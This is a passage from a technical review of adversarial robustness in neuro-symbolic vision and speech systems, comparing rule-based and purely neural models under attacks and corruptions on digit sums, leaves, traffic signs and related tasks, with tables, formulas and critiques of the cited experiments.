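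As before, Scallop uses only the $k$ most probable proofs of each answer. With $k=3$, it computes the probability that two digits sum to 9 from the three most probable of the ten pairs with that sum.

Richards and colleagues also reduced $k$ to 1 at test time to check whether using unlikely proofs makes the system easier to attack. This changed the accuracy lost under attack by less than half a percentage point on digit sums and not at all on leaves.

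The ranges in the table cover the values of $k$ used in training. The last two columns show accuracy under attack, calculated as clean accuracy times the share of it that remained. Attack budgets differ between tasks (the speech budget was only 0.001), so only models in the same row can be compared.

| Task | Clean accuracy, neural | Clean accuracy, with rules | Relative loss, neural | Relative loss, with rules | Accuracy under attack, neural | Accuracy under attack, with rules |
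|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5–4.9% | 90.5% | 93.8–94.2% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% | 79.9% | 91.2–91.3% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% | 0.3% | 85.9–86.3% |
| 3s and 4s in 2 images | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.4% | 3.2–3.6% | 94.0% | 95.7–96.1% |
| 3s and 4s in 3 images | 98.8% | 98.7–98.9% | 10.0% | 4.5–5.0% | 88.9% | 94.0–94.3% |
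| 3s and 4s in 5 images | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% | 66.9% | 89.3–91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% | 2.2% | 1.9–4.1% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% | 34.5% | 18.2–26.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% | 29.0% | 11.1–16.2% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% | 20.8% | 0.7–2.1% |

### Why a rule for adding or counting helps

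The most dramatic result, for the sum of five digits, is poor evidence about robustness because the baseline for that task never learned to add. Counting 3s and 4s in five images is a better test. The baseline and the Scallop models both do this almost perfectly on clean images, but under attack the baseline's accuracy falls to 66.9%, while the Scallop models stay around 90%.

A calculation from these figures, which is not in the paper, suggests where the advantage comes from. Suppose that under attack the network still reads each digit correctly with probability $q$, that errors are independent, and that any misread digit spoils the sum. Accuracy on $n$ digits is then

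$$A_n \approx q^n.$$

For the Scallop models with $k=3$, accuracy under attack is 94.2% with two digits, 91.3% with three and 86.3% with five. All three figures give a $q$ of about 0.97. The attack seems to make the digit network misread images at the same rate however many there are, and the rule carries those errors into the answer. The same calculation for the baseline gives 0.95 with two digits and 0.93 with three, so its accuracy falls faster than accumulated misreadings would explain.

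This is probably because the baseline has a second part that can be fooled: its last layers, which learned addition only from examples. An attacker can push the image features into combinations that did not appear in training. A written rule receives probabilities over ten digits and adds them correctly whatever they are. Longer lists of images give a learned adder more combinations to cover, so the rule helps more.

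Another possible reason is that the neuro-symbolic model's encoder became better at recognizing digits. The two encoders have the same architecture but different weights, since this one had to learn to tell digits apart for the program, while the other only had to produce features that its own last layers could use. Freezing one trained encoder and attaching both the program and the other model's last layers to it would separate the two effects, but Richards and colleagues didn't do this. In the backdoor experiments of Corallo and colleagues, the neuro-symbolic model's encoder still learned the trigger, which is evidence against the idea that rules make perception more robust, at least for that kind of attack.

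The results for corruptions point the same way on digits. Richards and colleagues report none for speech or Pathfinder.

| Task | Relative loss, neural | Relative loss, with rules | Accuracy under corruption, neural | Accuracy under corruption, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 37.8% | 20.0–26.3% | 61.2% | 72.7–78.9% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 48.3% | 35.2–35.3% | 50.4% | 63.3–63.4% |
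| Sum of 5 digits | 58.4% | 47.6–47.9% | 11.8% | 50.2–50.7% |
| 3s and 4s in 2 images | 10.2% | 6.5–6.7% | 89.3% | 92.6–92.8% |
| 3s and 4s in 3 images | 15.5% | 8.8–10.1% | 83.5% | 88.9–90.0% |
| 3s and 4s in 5 images | 27.8% | 13.4–14.5% | 70.4% | 83.9–85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.6% | 18.6–21.7% | 62.1% | 55.4–58.2% |
| Leaves | 30.2% | 27.5–30.2% | 60.2% | 56.5–61.6% |

Corruption reduced the Scallop models' accuracy on digit sums far more than the attack did, because the attacker could change no pixel by more than 0.03, while fog or rotation can change a digit much more. The small losses under attack therefore don't show that these systems would withstand a stronger attack.

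Accuracy also falls much less for counting than for adding. Misreading a 7 as a 1 changes the sum but not the number of 3s and 4s.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. The two Scallop models for two-digit sums differ only in $k$ and have the same clean accuracy, yet corruption reduced accuracy by 20.0% for one and 26.3% for the other. Since $k$ hardly matters elsewhere, the six-point difference may well be chance variation between training runs, and Richards and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs for these comparisons. A gap of three or four points, as on counting with two images, therefore means little by itself, but the gaps on five images are too large to dismiss as chance.

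### Why concepts that are hard to see do not help

On CIFAR-10, the rules bring no clear benefit. Every model falls below random guessing under attack, so the ranking means little. Under corruption, the neural model leads by about four to seven points, roughly as much as on clean images.

The reason may lie in the knowledge base, which distinguishes a cat from a dog by one concept, "has retractable claws", that a small photograph almost never shows. It distinguishes a deer from a horse only by antlers, which many deer lack. The network therefore has to learn whatever visual cue separates the classes in the training data, as the plain classifier does, and attach these concept names to it.

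Richards and colleagues also chose the fewest concepts that would tell the classes apart. As a result, eight of the ten classes differ from some other class in a single concept, and an attacker who flips that concept changes the answer. In the digit tasks, the rule replaced a calculation that is hard for the network to learn. Here the rule only looks up a class in a table of concepts, which is easy to learn, and the concepts are as hard to learn as the classes, so the rule doesn't make the network's task any easier.

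Part of the deficit may come from reducing an image to 11 concepts, which discards information, rather than from the rules. Narrowing a layer in a purely neural model can have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as one layer's relative width shrank to a fifth. Accuracy on clean images also fell, while robustness to attack was low at every width.

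On the leaf task, attack reduced the Scallop models to between 18% and 26% accuracy, compared with 34.5% for the baseline, and corruption produced no consistent difference. This was despite the task having visible properties, shape and margin, that should make it better suited to a neuro-symbolic system.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* gives evidence that concepts such as a leaf's margin, shape and texture can be harder to see than they sound. It compares trained Scallop models with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model that names the concepts without any training for the task. Human raters checked the concepts Scallop had used for leaves that it classified correctly and Gemini did not. They judged the margin wrong in 58.8% of cases and the shape wrong in 60.0%. On texture, the raters agreed barely more than chance (a Cohen's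 kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so people probably can't judge texture from these photographs.

These cases were selected, so they don't give the error rate over all leaves. But they show that a correct answer can depend on a concept people don't see in the picture. In one example, a folded leaf looks oblong, but the right answer requires "elliptical". A network that learned to output "elliptical" there must be using some other cue. That cue may be faint enough for a small perturbation to erase, but nobody has tested this.

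The same work added 3% noise to the images, which left them easy to see. Trained neuro-symbolic models lost 11 points of accuracy on leaves and 21 on handwritten arithmetic expressions, while programs that took their input from prompted general-purpose models lost 6 points on each. Both designs still used the rules, so the difference comes from the perception network. The trained models had probably overfitted to a small data set.

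Spoken words are harder to explain. Phonemes are audible, and most of the 13 words differ in several of them, so one might expect a single misheard phoneme to do little harm. The Scallop model with $k=15$ was in fact slightly better than the baseline on clean recordings (87.7% against 86.2%), but under attack it kept 13% accuracy against the baseline's 29%. Richards and colleagues report no check of whether the predicted phonemes matched the sounds. They also trained the two models with different loss functions, so this comparison is less well matched than the one on digits. (Of the four Scallop speech models, only the one with $k=20$ had a smaller accuracy gap between speaker groups than the baseline.)

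### Pathfinder and the single dot

For Pathfinder, the perception network is supposed to mark where the dots are and which neighbouring points a line connects. It outputs 1,024 dot scores, one for each pixel of a 32 × 32 image, and 1,984 connection scores. The program then checks whether a chain of connections joins the two dots.

Clean accuracy was almost the same with and without rules, at about 73%. However, when Richards and colleagues plotted the predicted dots and connections over the images, the predictions bore no relation to the drawings. The network activated the same small region for every image and switched a single dot on or off. The program found a connection and output yes when the dot was on, and output no when it was off. The network had computed the answer by some unknown means and used the dot to make the program output it, which is an extreme case of a reasoning shortcut.

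Under attack, accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 2.1% for the Scallop models, which use rules, and to 20.8% for the baseline. The baseline resisted the attack more often, but all the models were useless in practice, since random guessing would give 50%.

This result shows that a system with a correct rule and a good accuracy score can still reason incorrectly. The rule about paths was true, and the system applied it every time. Explicit concepts did offer a real advantage, because plotting them was enough to expose the fault. The baseline may rely on an equally arbitrary cue, but it has no dot and path concepts to plot.

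It is unclear whether the shortcut caused the extra vulnerability. Richards and colleagues describe the two as closely related, plausibly because changing one dot score is easier for an attacker than breaking or building a path. But they had no Pathfinder model with properly grounded concepts for comparison. The Scallop models also differ from the baseline in their output layers, and the attack ran for only ten steps, so a longer one might have closed the gap by breaking the baseline too. On leaves and speech, the models with rules also lost more accuracy, without a demonstrated shortcut of this kind. To settle the question, one could train the same network with labels for the dots and paths, confirm that it marks them correctly, and attack it again.

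### Tests on other designs

Some newer systems use a large pretrained vision-language model, which takes both images and text, as the perception network. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested one such system, VLC, in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* In VLC, the model identifies the objects in an image and a logic circuit applies the rule. They disturbed the inputs by changing the number of objects. One task was exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the handwritten digits are 1s.

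A vision-language model trained to answer directly from images with three digits scored 99.8% on such images, but 46.6% with five digits and 52.0% with seven, which is no better than guessing. VLC scored 97.4% with three digits, 72.8% with five and 60.3% with seven. It lost less accuracy, but still more than a third, because the model misread more digits in longer rows. Training the model to recognize digits, again on rows of three, raised VLC's accuracy with seven digits to 83.8%.

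A comparison with Prism isolates the effect of the rules better than anything in the Scallop study. Prism, an existing method, uses the same vision model and prompts as VLC but passes the recognized objects to a language model instead of a circuit. On XOR with five digits, Prism scored 50.2% and VLC scored 72.8%. Since the two recognize objects about equally well, the difference must come almost entirely from the reasoning step. Both of Prism's models had only 7 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

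Chen and colleagues also show that how much concept errors reduce answer accuracy depends on the form of the rule. When VLC added multi-digit numbers, its answer accuracy was almost identical to its concept accuracy (52.1% for both with seven digits). On a task that asks whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour, concept accuracy with seven objects was only 62.4%, but 92.2% of the answers were right. The model can misread an object in this task and still answer correctly, for example when two pairs of objects break the rule and it misreads only one pair.

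Uncertain perception can also reduce the accuracy of a system that reasons well. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested two language models built for long reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on text puzzles like those in intelligence tests, where a row of panels follows a hidden rule. To imitate imperfect vision, they added ten irrelevant random attributes to each panel and replaced each definite value with a probability spread over three neighbouring values.

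With both disturbances, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 17.0% and R1's from 82.8% to 23.2%. Guessing gives 12.5%. The accuracy of ARLC, a neuro-symbolic system made for these puzzles, fell from 93.2% to 82.9% on average over five training runs. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, also finds that large reasoning models fail under this kind of uncertainty.

But ARLC had help. It scores each candidate answer by adding up how well the candidate fits on each attribute, and for this test Camposampiero and colleagues divided each attribute's contribution by an entropy:

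$$S = \sum_{\text{attr}} \frac{S_{\text{attr}}}{H(s_{\text{attr}})}, \qquad H(s) = -\sum_{r} p_r \log p_r.$$

Here $p_r$ is the system's confidence that rule $r$ governs the attribute. With four possible rules, an attribute with confidences of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.17, and one with 0.25 for every rule has an entropy of about 1.39, so the first counts about eight times as much. Random attributes fit no rule, so they count for little. This weighting is a sensible use of explicit rules, but it is also a filter designed for one of the two disturbances. The language models, which date from early 2025, had no such filter and had to process much longer prompts.

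On text problems, too, a method that loses less accuracy can still be less accurate overall. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports that the accuracy of LINC, which uses a language model to translate problems for a theorem prover, changed by less than 5% on counterfactual versions of the problems. The accuracy of purely neural methods mostly changed by more than 10%, but they were generally more accurate than LINC on both the original and counterfactual problems.

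Concept bottleneck models are borderline neuro-symbolic systems. They predict a list of concepts and then compute the class from those concepts alone, usually with a learned layer instead of written rules. In earlier studies, Rasheed and colleagues found that these models improved accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, whereas Sinha and colleagues found the concepts easy to disturb. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) adds that an attack on one attribute can lower accuracy on others, which would weaken any system whose concepts share an encoder, as the leaf concepts do.

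To find out why the results conflict, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Interpretable but Fragile?*, 2026) compared a bottleneck model with a standard classifier on the same ResNet-50 network. They used artificial images, which let them disturb either the code a generator turns into an image or the concepts the image should show. On pictures of birds, small random changes to the code altered the standard classifier's answer in 27.1% of cases and the bottleneck model's in 31.4%. Flipping five of the 15 concepts altered the standard classifier's answer in 77.7% of cases and the bottleneck model's in 80.1%. Only the difference for five flips remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On an easier set with ten classes, few of either model's answers changed until the disturbance was large.

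Deliberate attacks gave a clearer contrast. The bottleneck was more robust than the standard classifier when the attacker altered the generator's code but less robust when the attacker altered the concepts, so both earlier findings could be right. One weakness of the measure is that a bird with five attributes changed may really belong to another species, in which case a changed answer is not an error. Zhang and colleagues also note that their tests do not replace attacks on the pixels of real photographs.

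How the concept layer represents concepts also affects accuracy on disturbed inputs. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares two bottleneck designs on small photographs in 100 classes, with 15 types of corruption. The hyperbolic design was more accurate in 13 of the 15 settings. The concepts it found in an image before and after corruption also overlapped more, by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

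## Defences built from rules and redundant attributes

The digit adder cannot detect a misread digit, but a road sign gives a system more to check. Its shape, colour and symbol all help to identify it, so a system that reads these attributes separately can notice when one does not fit the others. Some systems use this redundancy as a defence by combining several attributes each time they give an answer. Others apply rules only during training, to make a network's attributes agree with its classes. (Attributes are concepts, such as "octagonal" or "red".)

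### Detectors that can outvote a fooled classifier

KEMLP, the road-sign pipeline described earlier, supports a main classifier with weaker detectors for colour, shape and content. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Nezihe Merve Gürel, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave each of the pipeline's permissive and preventive rules a weight.

Suppose the question is whether a sign is a stop sign, so that the answer $o$ is 1 or 0. Write $s_*$ for the main classifier's output, $s_i$ for the detectors with permissive rules and $s_j$ for those with preventive rules. Then

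$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o=s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big).$$

Each possible answer's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies plus a constant $b_o$, and the answer with the higher score is more probable.

Suppose an attacker alters a speed-limit sign so that the main classifier reads it as a stop sign. In this example, the main classifier has a weight of 1.5 and each rule has a weight of 2 (invented numbers), ignoring the constant. The main classifier adds 1.5 to "stop sign". The octagon detector finds no octagon, so "stop sign" would break the rule that stop signs are octagonal, and the rule adds 2 only to "not a stop sign". The letter detector's rule is that the letters STOP imply a stop sign. It finds no letters, so both answers satisfy the rule and it has no effect on the odds. The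 odds against a stop sign are $e^{2}$ to $e^{1.5}$, or about 1.6 to 1, and the system gives the right answer.

Training sets the weights. A detector earns a large weight if it remains reliable on attacked images, even if it is less accurate than the main classifier on clean ones. Gürel and colleagues also prove that many weak detectors can make up for a completely fooled classifier. Suppose there are $n$ permissive and $n$ preventive detectors. Each gives its evidence in a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases where it should, and in a smaller fraction $\epsilon$ of the cases where it should not. The main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. If the two answers are equally common, the pipeline's accuracy over clean and attacked images together is at least

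$$1 - \exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, two detectors of each kind guarantee only 63%, but ten of each kind guarantee 99.3%.

The proof assumes that the detectors' errors are independent given the true label, on both clean and attacked images. This is a strong assumption because all the detectors receive the same image. Extra detectors add no protection if one perturbation fools them all.

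The experiments used 12 types of German traffic sign. The table shows accuracy under PGD-style attacks, with and without the detectors and rules. Adversarial training, the standard neural defence, trains a network on attacked images, with or without clean ones.

| Main classifier | Clean images | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, alone | 99.4% | 43.1% | 3.6% |
| Plain, with detectors and rules | 98.3% | 71.8% | 26.1% |
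| Adversarially trained, alone | 93.7% | 71.8% | 13.0% |
| Adversarially trained, with detectors and rules | 96.8% | 81.6% | 30.6% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the detectors and rules raised a plain classifier's accuracy to exactly the same level as adversarial training did, and reduced accuracy on clean images much less. Combining the two defences worked better than either alone. On stop signs physically altered by an attacker, accuracy rose from 5% to 87.5%, but the scores differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a test set of about 40 images.

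However, the attacker in these tests had full access to the main classifier and computed each perturbation to fool that classifier alone. Such tests can make these systems look safer than they are. Gürel and colleagues did attack the whole pipeline, but only indirectly, by training a copy of it and using the attacks that worked on the copy against the original.

Corruptions are a partial check, because they disturb every detector. In ordinary fog, adding the detectors and rules raised the plain classifier's accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 76.2% to 78.1%. In fog that an attacker had computed to mislead the main classifier, they raised it by 17.3 points, from 59.7% to 77.0%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the two fogs differ in strength and the pipeline used different settings for the expected frequency of attacks. But the result is what one would expect if the detectors help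 most when the disturbance is aimed at something else. The detectors and rules helped more against low contrast than against ordinary fog, raising accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4%.

### A larger set of rules

KEMLP was small partly because exact inference becomes very slow as the number of connected rules grows. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) can use far more rules because it approximates inference with a graph network, a neural network that passes information along the connections between attributes and classes. To recognize 50 kinds of animal, it uses 85 attributes, 28 broader groups such as "big cat", and 1,590 rules, for example that a raccoon is furry.

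Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation of a given size will change the result. Because the guarantee covers every such perturbation, the measure does not depend on an attack that might target only the main classifier. They measure perturbation size by the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For the animal photographs, a perturbation of size 2, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by only about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels.

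Their most useful baseline, MultiTask, is a single network that learns the attributes alongside the classes but has no rules to connect them, so it shows how much the attribute labels help by themselves. The Word50 task in the table is to recognize one of 50 known five-letter words from distorted images of its letters.

| Model | Animals, radius 0 | Animals, radius 2 | Words, radius 0 | Words, radius 0.5 |
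|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 59.6% | 22.8% | 42.0% | 8.0% |
| MultiTask | 51.6% | 34.0% | 49.2% | 11.8% |
| Best other baseline at the larger radius | 54.0% | 36.0% | 55.6% | 24.8% |
| CARE | 87.0% | 61.8% | 97.2% | 73.6% |

CARE is far ahead in every column, but for animals most of its lead is already there at radius 0. The certification method adds random noise to every image, so the figures at radius 0 measure accuracy on noisy images without an attacker. Between radius 0 and radius 2, accuracy falls at similar rates, by 29% for CARE and 34% for MultiTask.

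For words, CARE also declines more slowly, losing 24% of its accuracy while MultiTask loses 76%, probably because a list of known words is highly redundant. Only 50 of the nearly 12 million possible five-letter strings are on the list, so a misread letter usually produces a string that is not on it, and the other four letters identify the right word.

On road signs, by contrast, CARE raised certified accuracy at radius 0.4 only from 83.3% to 84.4%. The best baseline was already good there, which left less room for improvement.

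The comparison with MultiTask does not isolate the effect of the rules. CARE has separate networks for its classes and attributes, while MultiTask has one network with several outputs. CARE's graph network also learns from the correct labels. Some of CARE's gain may therefore come from having more networks and a better-trained last stage.

### How many attributes separate two classes

In KEMLP and CARE, the main classifier looks at the whole image, and the attributes correct its prediction. The neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) in Weixin Chen and Han Zhao's *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* has no main classifier. It first recognizes attributes, then computes the class from them alone. In place of hand-written rules, the second step uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that learns from data how likely each class is for any combination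 of attributes.

With $K$ attributes, the probability of class $y$ for image $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a_1,\dots,a_K} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k(a_k \mid x)\Big)\, P_{\text{circuit}}(y \mid a_1,\dots,a_K).$$

This is the digit adder's formula, except that the circuit gives each class a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it as a written rule would.

Chen and Zhao ask how far an attack can move the class probabilities. They measure the change by the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities and runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different). If the attributes are independent given the image, then

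$$d_{TV}(\text{classes}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_{TV}(\text{attribute } k).$$

If an attack shifts each of three attributes by 0.02, the class probabilities shift by at most 0.06. The circuit's class probabilities add up to 1 for every combination of attributes, so it can pass on the probability that the attack has moved from one combination to another but can't enlarge it.

The same proof covers the digit adder, because a written rule is a circuit that always assigns one answer a probability of 1. It does not cover systems that discard impossible readings and rescale the rest, as in Teso's example of two digits that add up to 5. When the valid readings have a very small total probability, dividing by that total can turn a small change into a large one.

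Chen and Zhao conclude that the circuit adds no vulnerability of its own, and that the whole system's robustness depends only on how robust its attribute recognition is. Their bound is useful for small shifts, but it guarantees nothing against a strong attack, because three shifts of 0.8 add up to a bound of 2.4 and no change can exceed 1. The bound also does not show that redundant attributes help, and an ordinary NPC may waste the redundancy.

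Suppose the only two signs are a red, round no-entry sign with a slash and an invented blue, square sign with an arrow. Each attribute has only these two possible values. On a clean picture of the no-entry sign, the network gives each correct attribute a probability of 0.9, so the combination "red, circle, slash" has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729. If an attack on the colour cuts the probability of "red" to 0.1, the probability of that combination falls to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the probability of "blue, circle, slash" rises to 0.729.

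No sign in the training data was blue and round with a slash, so the circuit was never trained to classify that combination. The combination now has most of the probability, and the circuit could assign it to either class. A person would still say the sign looks more like the no-entry sign, since two of the three attributes match.

The robust version, RNPC, keeps the trained attribute networks and the trained circuit and changes only how it combines them. It accepts near misses. To decide how near is near enough, Chen and Zhao count the attributes in which two combinations differ. Among the combinations that are common in the data, let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest such count between any two that belong to different classes. The radius is then

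$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min}-1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The two signs above have $d_{\min} = 3$, so $r = 1$, and a combination with one wrong attribute is still closer to the right sign than to the wrong one. If the classes differed in four attributes, the radius would still be 1, because a combination with two wrong attributes would lie exactly halfway. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, use the same calculation.

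The neighbourhood of a class contains its common combinations and all the uncommon ones that differ from one of these in at most $r$ attributes. RNPC adds up the probability of each whole neighbourhood, and treats it as evidence for the combinations at the centre:

$$\Phi(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(\text{neighbourhood of } c \mid x) \sum_{a \in V_c} P_{\text{circuit}}(y \mid a).$$

Here $c$ runs over the classes, $V_c$ is the set of common combinations for class $c$, and the system rescales the results to sum to 1. Chen and Zhao call this class-wise integration. It never has to query the circuit for a blue, round sign with a slash, because that combination counts towards the no-entry sign.

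For the no-entry sign, the neighbourhood includes the exact combination and the three combinations with one wrong attribute. The neighbourhood's probability is 0.729 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.972 on the clean picture and still 0.828 after the attack on colour. The table extends the example to attacks on more attributes. For each attribute attacked, the probability of the correct reading falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

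| Attributes attacked | Exact combination | Neighbourhood of the right sign | Neighbourhood of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.828 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.172 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.972 |

The system chooses the right class by a wide margin when one attribute is attacked, but the wrong class by the same margin when two are. The defence therefore depends on attacks staying within the radius. Beyond it, the procedure that repaired errors makes the system assign high confidence to the wrong class.

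Chen and Zhao also compare RNPC and NPC mathematically, assuming the attribute networks are randomized so that no permitted perturbation changes an average output by more than a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. The upper bound on the change in the class probabilities is then $\max\{1-e^{-K\epsilon},\, e^{K\epsilon}-1\}$ for RNPC. The bound for NPC is larger by a factor of half the number of attribute combinations, or 500 for three digits. A larger upper bound does not necessarily mean that the probabilities change more. In their experiment with this kind of noise, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.5, so even the smaller bound is about 3.5 for three digits. Since the change cannot exceed 1, neither bound limits it in that case.

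### What the experiments with RNPC show

The experiments used sums of three and five digits, artificially altered faces with eight attributes such as hair colour, and traffic signs with four attributes. The baselines were NPC and two concept bottleneck models, one that computes the class with a linear layer and one that uses learned logical rules. On clean images, every model scored at least 98.5% on every task.

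The main test used PGD to attack one attribute at a time. At the largest budget for digits, 0.11 (about 28 brightness levels), the networks almost never read the attacked digit correctly. On sums of five digits, NPC's accuracy fell below 40% while RNPC's stayed above 80%. The two systems share every trained weight, so the difference can come only from the way they combine attributes.

The results also depend on the radius as the theory predicts. RNPC's lead over the best baseline reached 45 points on three-digit sums (radius 1) when the attack targeted one digit, and 37 points on five-digit sums (radius 2) when it targeted two. The lead tended to shrink when the attack targeted more digits than the radius allows. On faces, NPC was already so robust that RNPC did almost no better.

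However, Chen and Zhao used only ten of the 1,000 possible triples of digits, such as 6-3-7 and 9-6-8, and chose them so that any two differ in every position. The system therefore only has to identify which of the ten triples it was given. If all triples were allowed, changing one digit would always change the sum, so $d_{\min}$ would be 1, the radius would be 0, and RNPC would correct nothing. The results show that redundancy can repair misread digits, but the redundancy here comes from the researchers' choice of triples, not from the rule of addition.

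Real traffic signs have the same problem. In the full German collection, some signs differ in only one of the four attributes, which gives a radius of 0. To get a radius of 1, Chen and Zhao merged a subset of the signs into four broad classes, one of which contains all the speed limits from 20 to 120. A car needs to tell these limits apart, but a system can sort signs into the merged classes without doing so.

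Even on this easier version, RNPC did no better than NPC, and both lost their lead over the other models as the budget grew. Chen and Zhao traced this to the attribute networks. Every diamond-shaped sign in the data is white, so a network meant to recognize white may respond to the diamond shape instead. That would explain why an attack on one attribute also lowered accuracy on the others, and a radius of 1 is too small to correct several wrong attributes.

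This happened although every attribute had its own small network. Many practical systems instead use one shared encoder for all the attribute outputs. A perturbation that moves the shared features towards those of another sign could then change the colour, shape and symbol together (the last row of the table above). Tests on separate digits do not expose this danger because each digit occupies its own part of the image, whereas a sign's colour and shape come from the same pixels. The experiments on signs are the closest evidence on this point, and they suggest that a shared encoder would be worse, although they do not measure this directly.

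Adversarial training can help the rules work as a defence by making the attribute networks more robust. When Chen and Zhao trained these networks on images in which an attack had targeted a randomly chosen attribute, an attack on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and both NPC and RNPC outperformed the other models at every attack budget.

They also propose enlarging the radius by adding attributes that carry new information, which takes more labelling, or, more simply, by repeating an existing attribute. Repetition turns the combinations (0,0) and (0,1) into (0,0,0) and (0,1,1), which differ in two places instead of one. But the added distance is only nominal if the copy comes from the same network, because an attack that changes the attribute also changes its copy. The second reading would protect the system only if it came from a detector that fails on different images.

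Another experiment shows why robustness by itself is a poor goal. Chen and Zhao also set the radius by hand, trying every value from 0 to 5 with five digits. At 5, every neighbourhood includes every possible combination, so the input no longer affects the answer. This made the system perfectly robust to attack, but its accuracy was 29.9% with or without one. The formula's value, 2, worked best under attack.

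The attacks tried to make chosen attributes wrong rather than to change the final class directly. An attacker who knows the radius would look for the set of $r+1$ attributes that is easiest to change and divide the budget among them. RNPC's formula consists of sums and products, so an attacker could follow its gradient back to the pixels, as Richards and colleagues did with Scallop. Chen and Zhao come closest to such an attack when they target several chosen digits at once, which lowered accuracy more than a heavier attack on a single digit did. Accuracy stayed above 80% under attacks on one digit, but it could be lower under the worst attack within the budget.

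### Penalizing broken rules during training

*NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) uses rules differently, applying them only through the training loss. A shared ResNet-18 encoder turns a picture of a traffic sign into 512 features. One output uses these features to predict which of 43 signs the picture shows, and others use them to predict attributes such as shape, colour and icon. A table of rules lists the attributes of every sign.

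At first, Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues penalized each attribute separately when it did not support the predicted sign, but this had little effect on robustness. They then combined all the attributes into a joint loss:

$$T = \min\left(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{\,w_j}}{p_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon},\; 1\right), \qquad L_{\text{joint}} = -\log(T+\varepsilon).$$

Here $p_{\text{class}}$ is the network's confidence in the sign, $p_j$ is its confidence in the $j$-th attribute that the sign should have, and $w_j$ is a weight that is larger for attributes the network recognises poorly. The $\varepsilon$ in this formula is a small constant that prevents division by zero, not an attack budget.

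Suppose the network predicts a stop sign with confidence 0.9, and gives "octagonal" 0.9, "red" 0.8 and the icon "STOP" 0.5. With all weights set to 1, the product is 0.36, so $T$ is 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 and the loss is about 0.92. If confidence in the icon rises to 0.95, $T$ rises to 0.76 and the loss falls to about 0.27. Training therefore pushes the network to be confident in a sign only when it is confident in all of that sign's attributes.

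Like the semantic loss described earlier, this loss does not penalize a consistent mistake. If an attack makes the network predict a yield sign with confidence 0.9 and each of three yield-sign attributes with confidence 0.97, the product of the attribute confidences is about 0.91, $T$ is 1 and the loss is practically zero. Only the ordinary classification loss penalizes this error, because it compares the prediction with the correct label.

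A further term compares the network's prediction with an even distribution over all the signs that share the correct sign's attributes, such as the speed limits. Confusing two speed limits therefore incurs a smaller penalty than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. The total loss adds both terms to the classification loss, and during adversarial training it applies to both clean and attacked images.

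The table gives the results on German traffic signs at a budget of 8/255, after ten passes through the training data.

| Training method | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Clean images and rules | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| FGSM images only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| FGSM and clean images, with rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.68% |
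| PGD images only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD and clean images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
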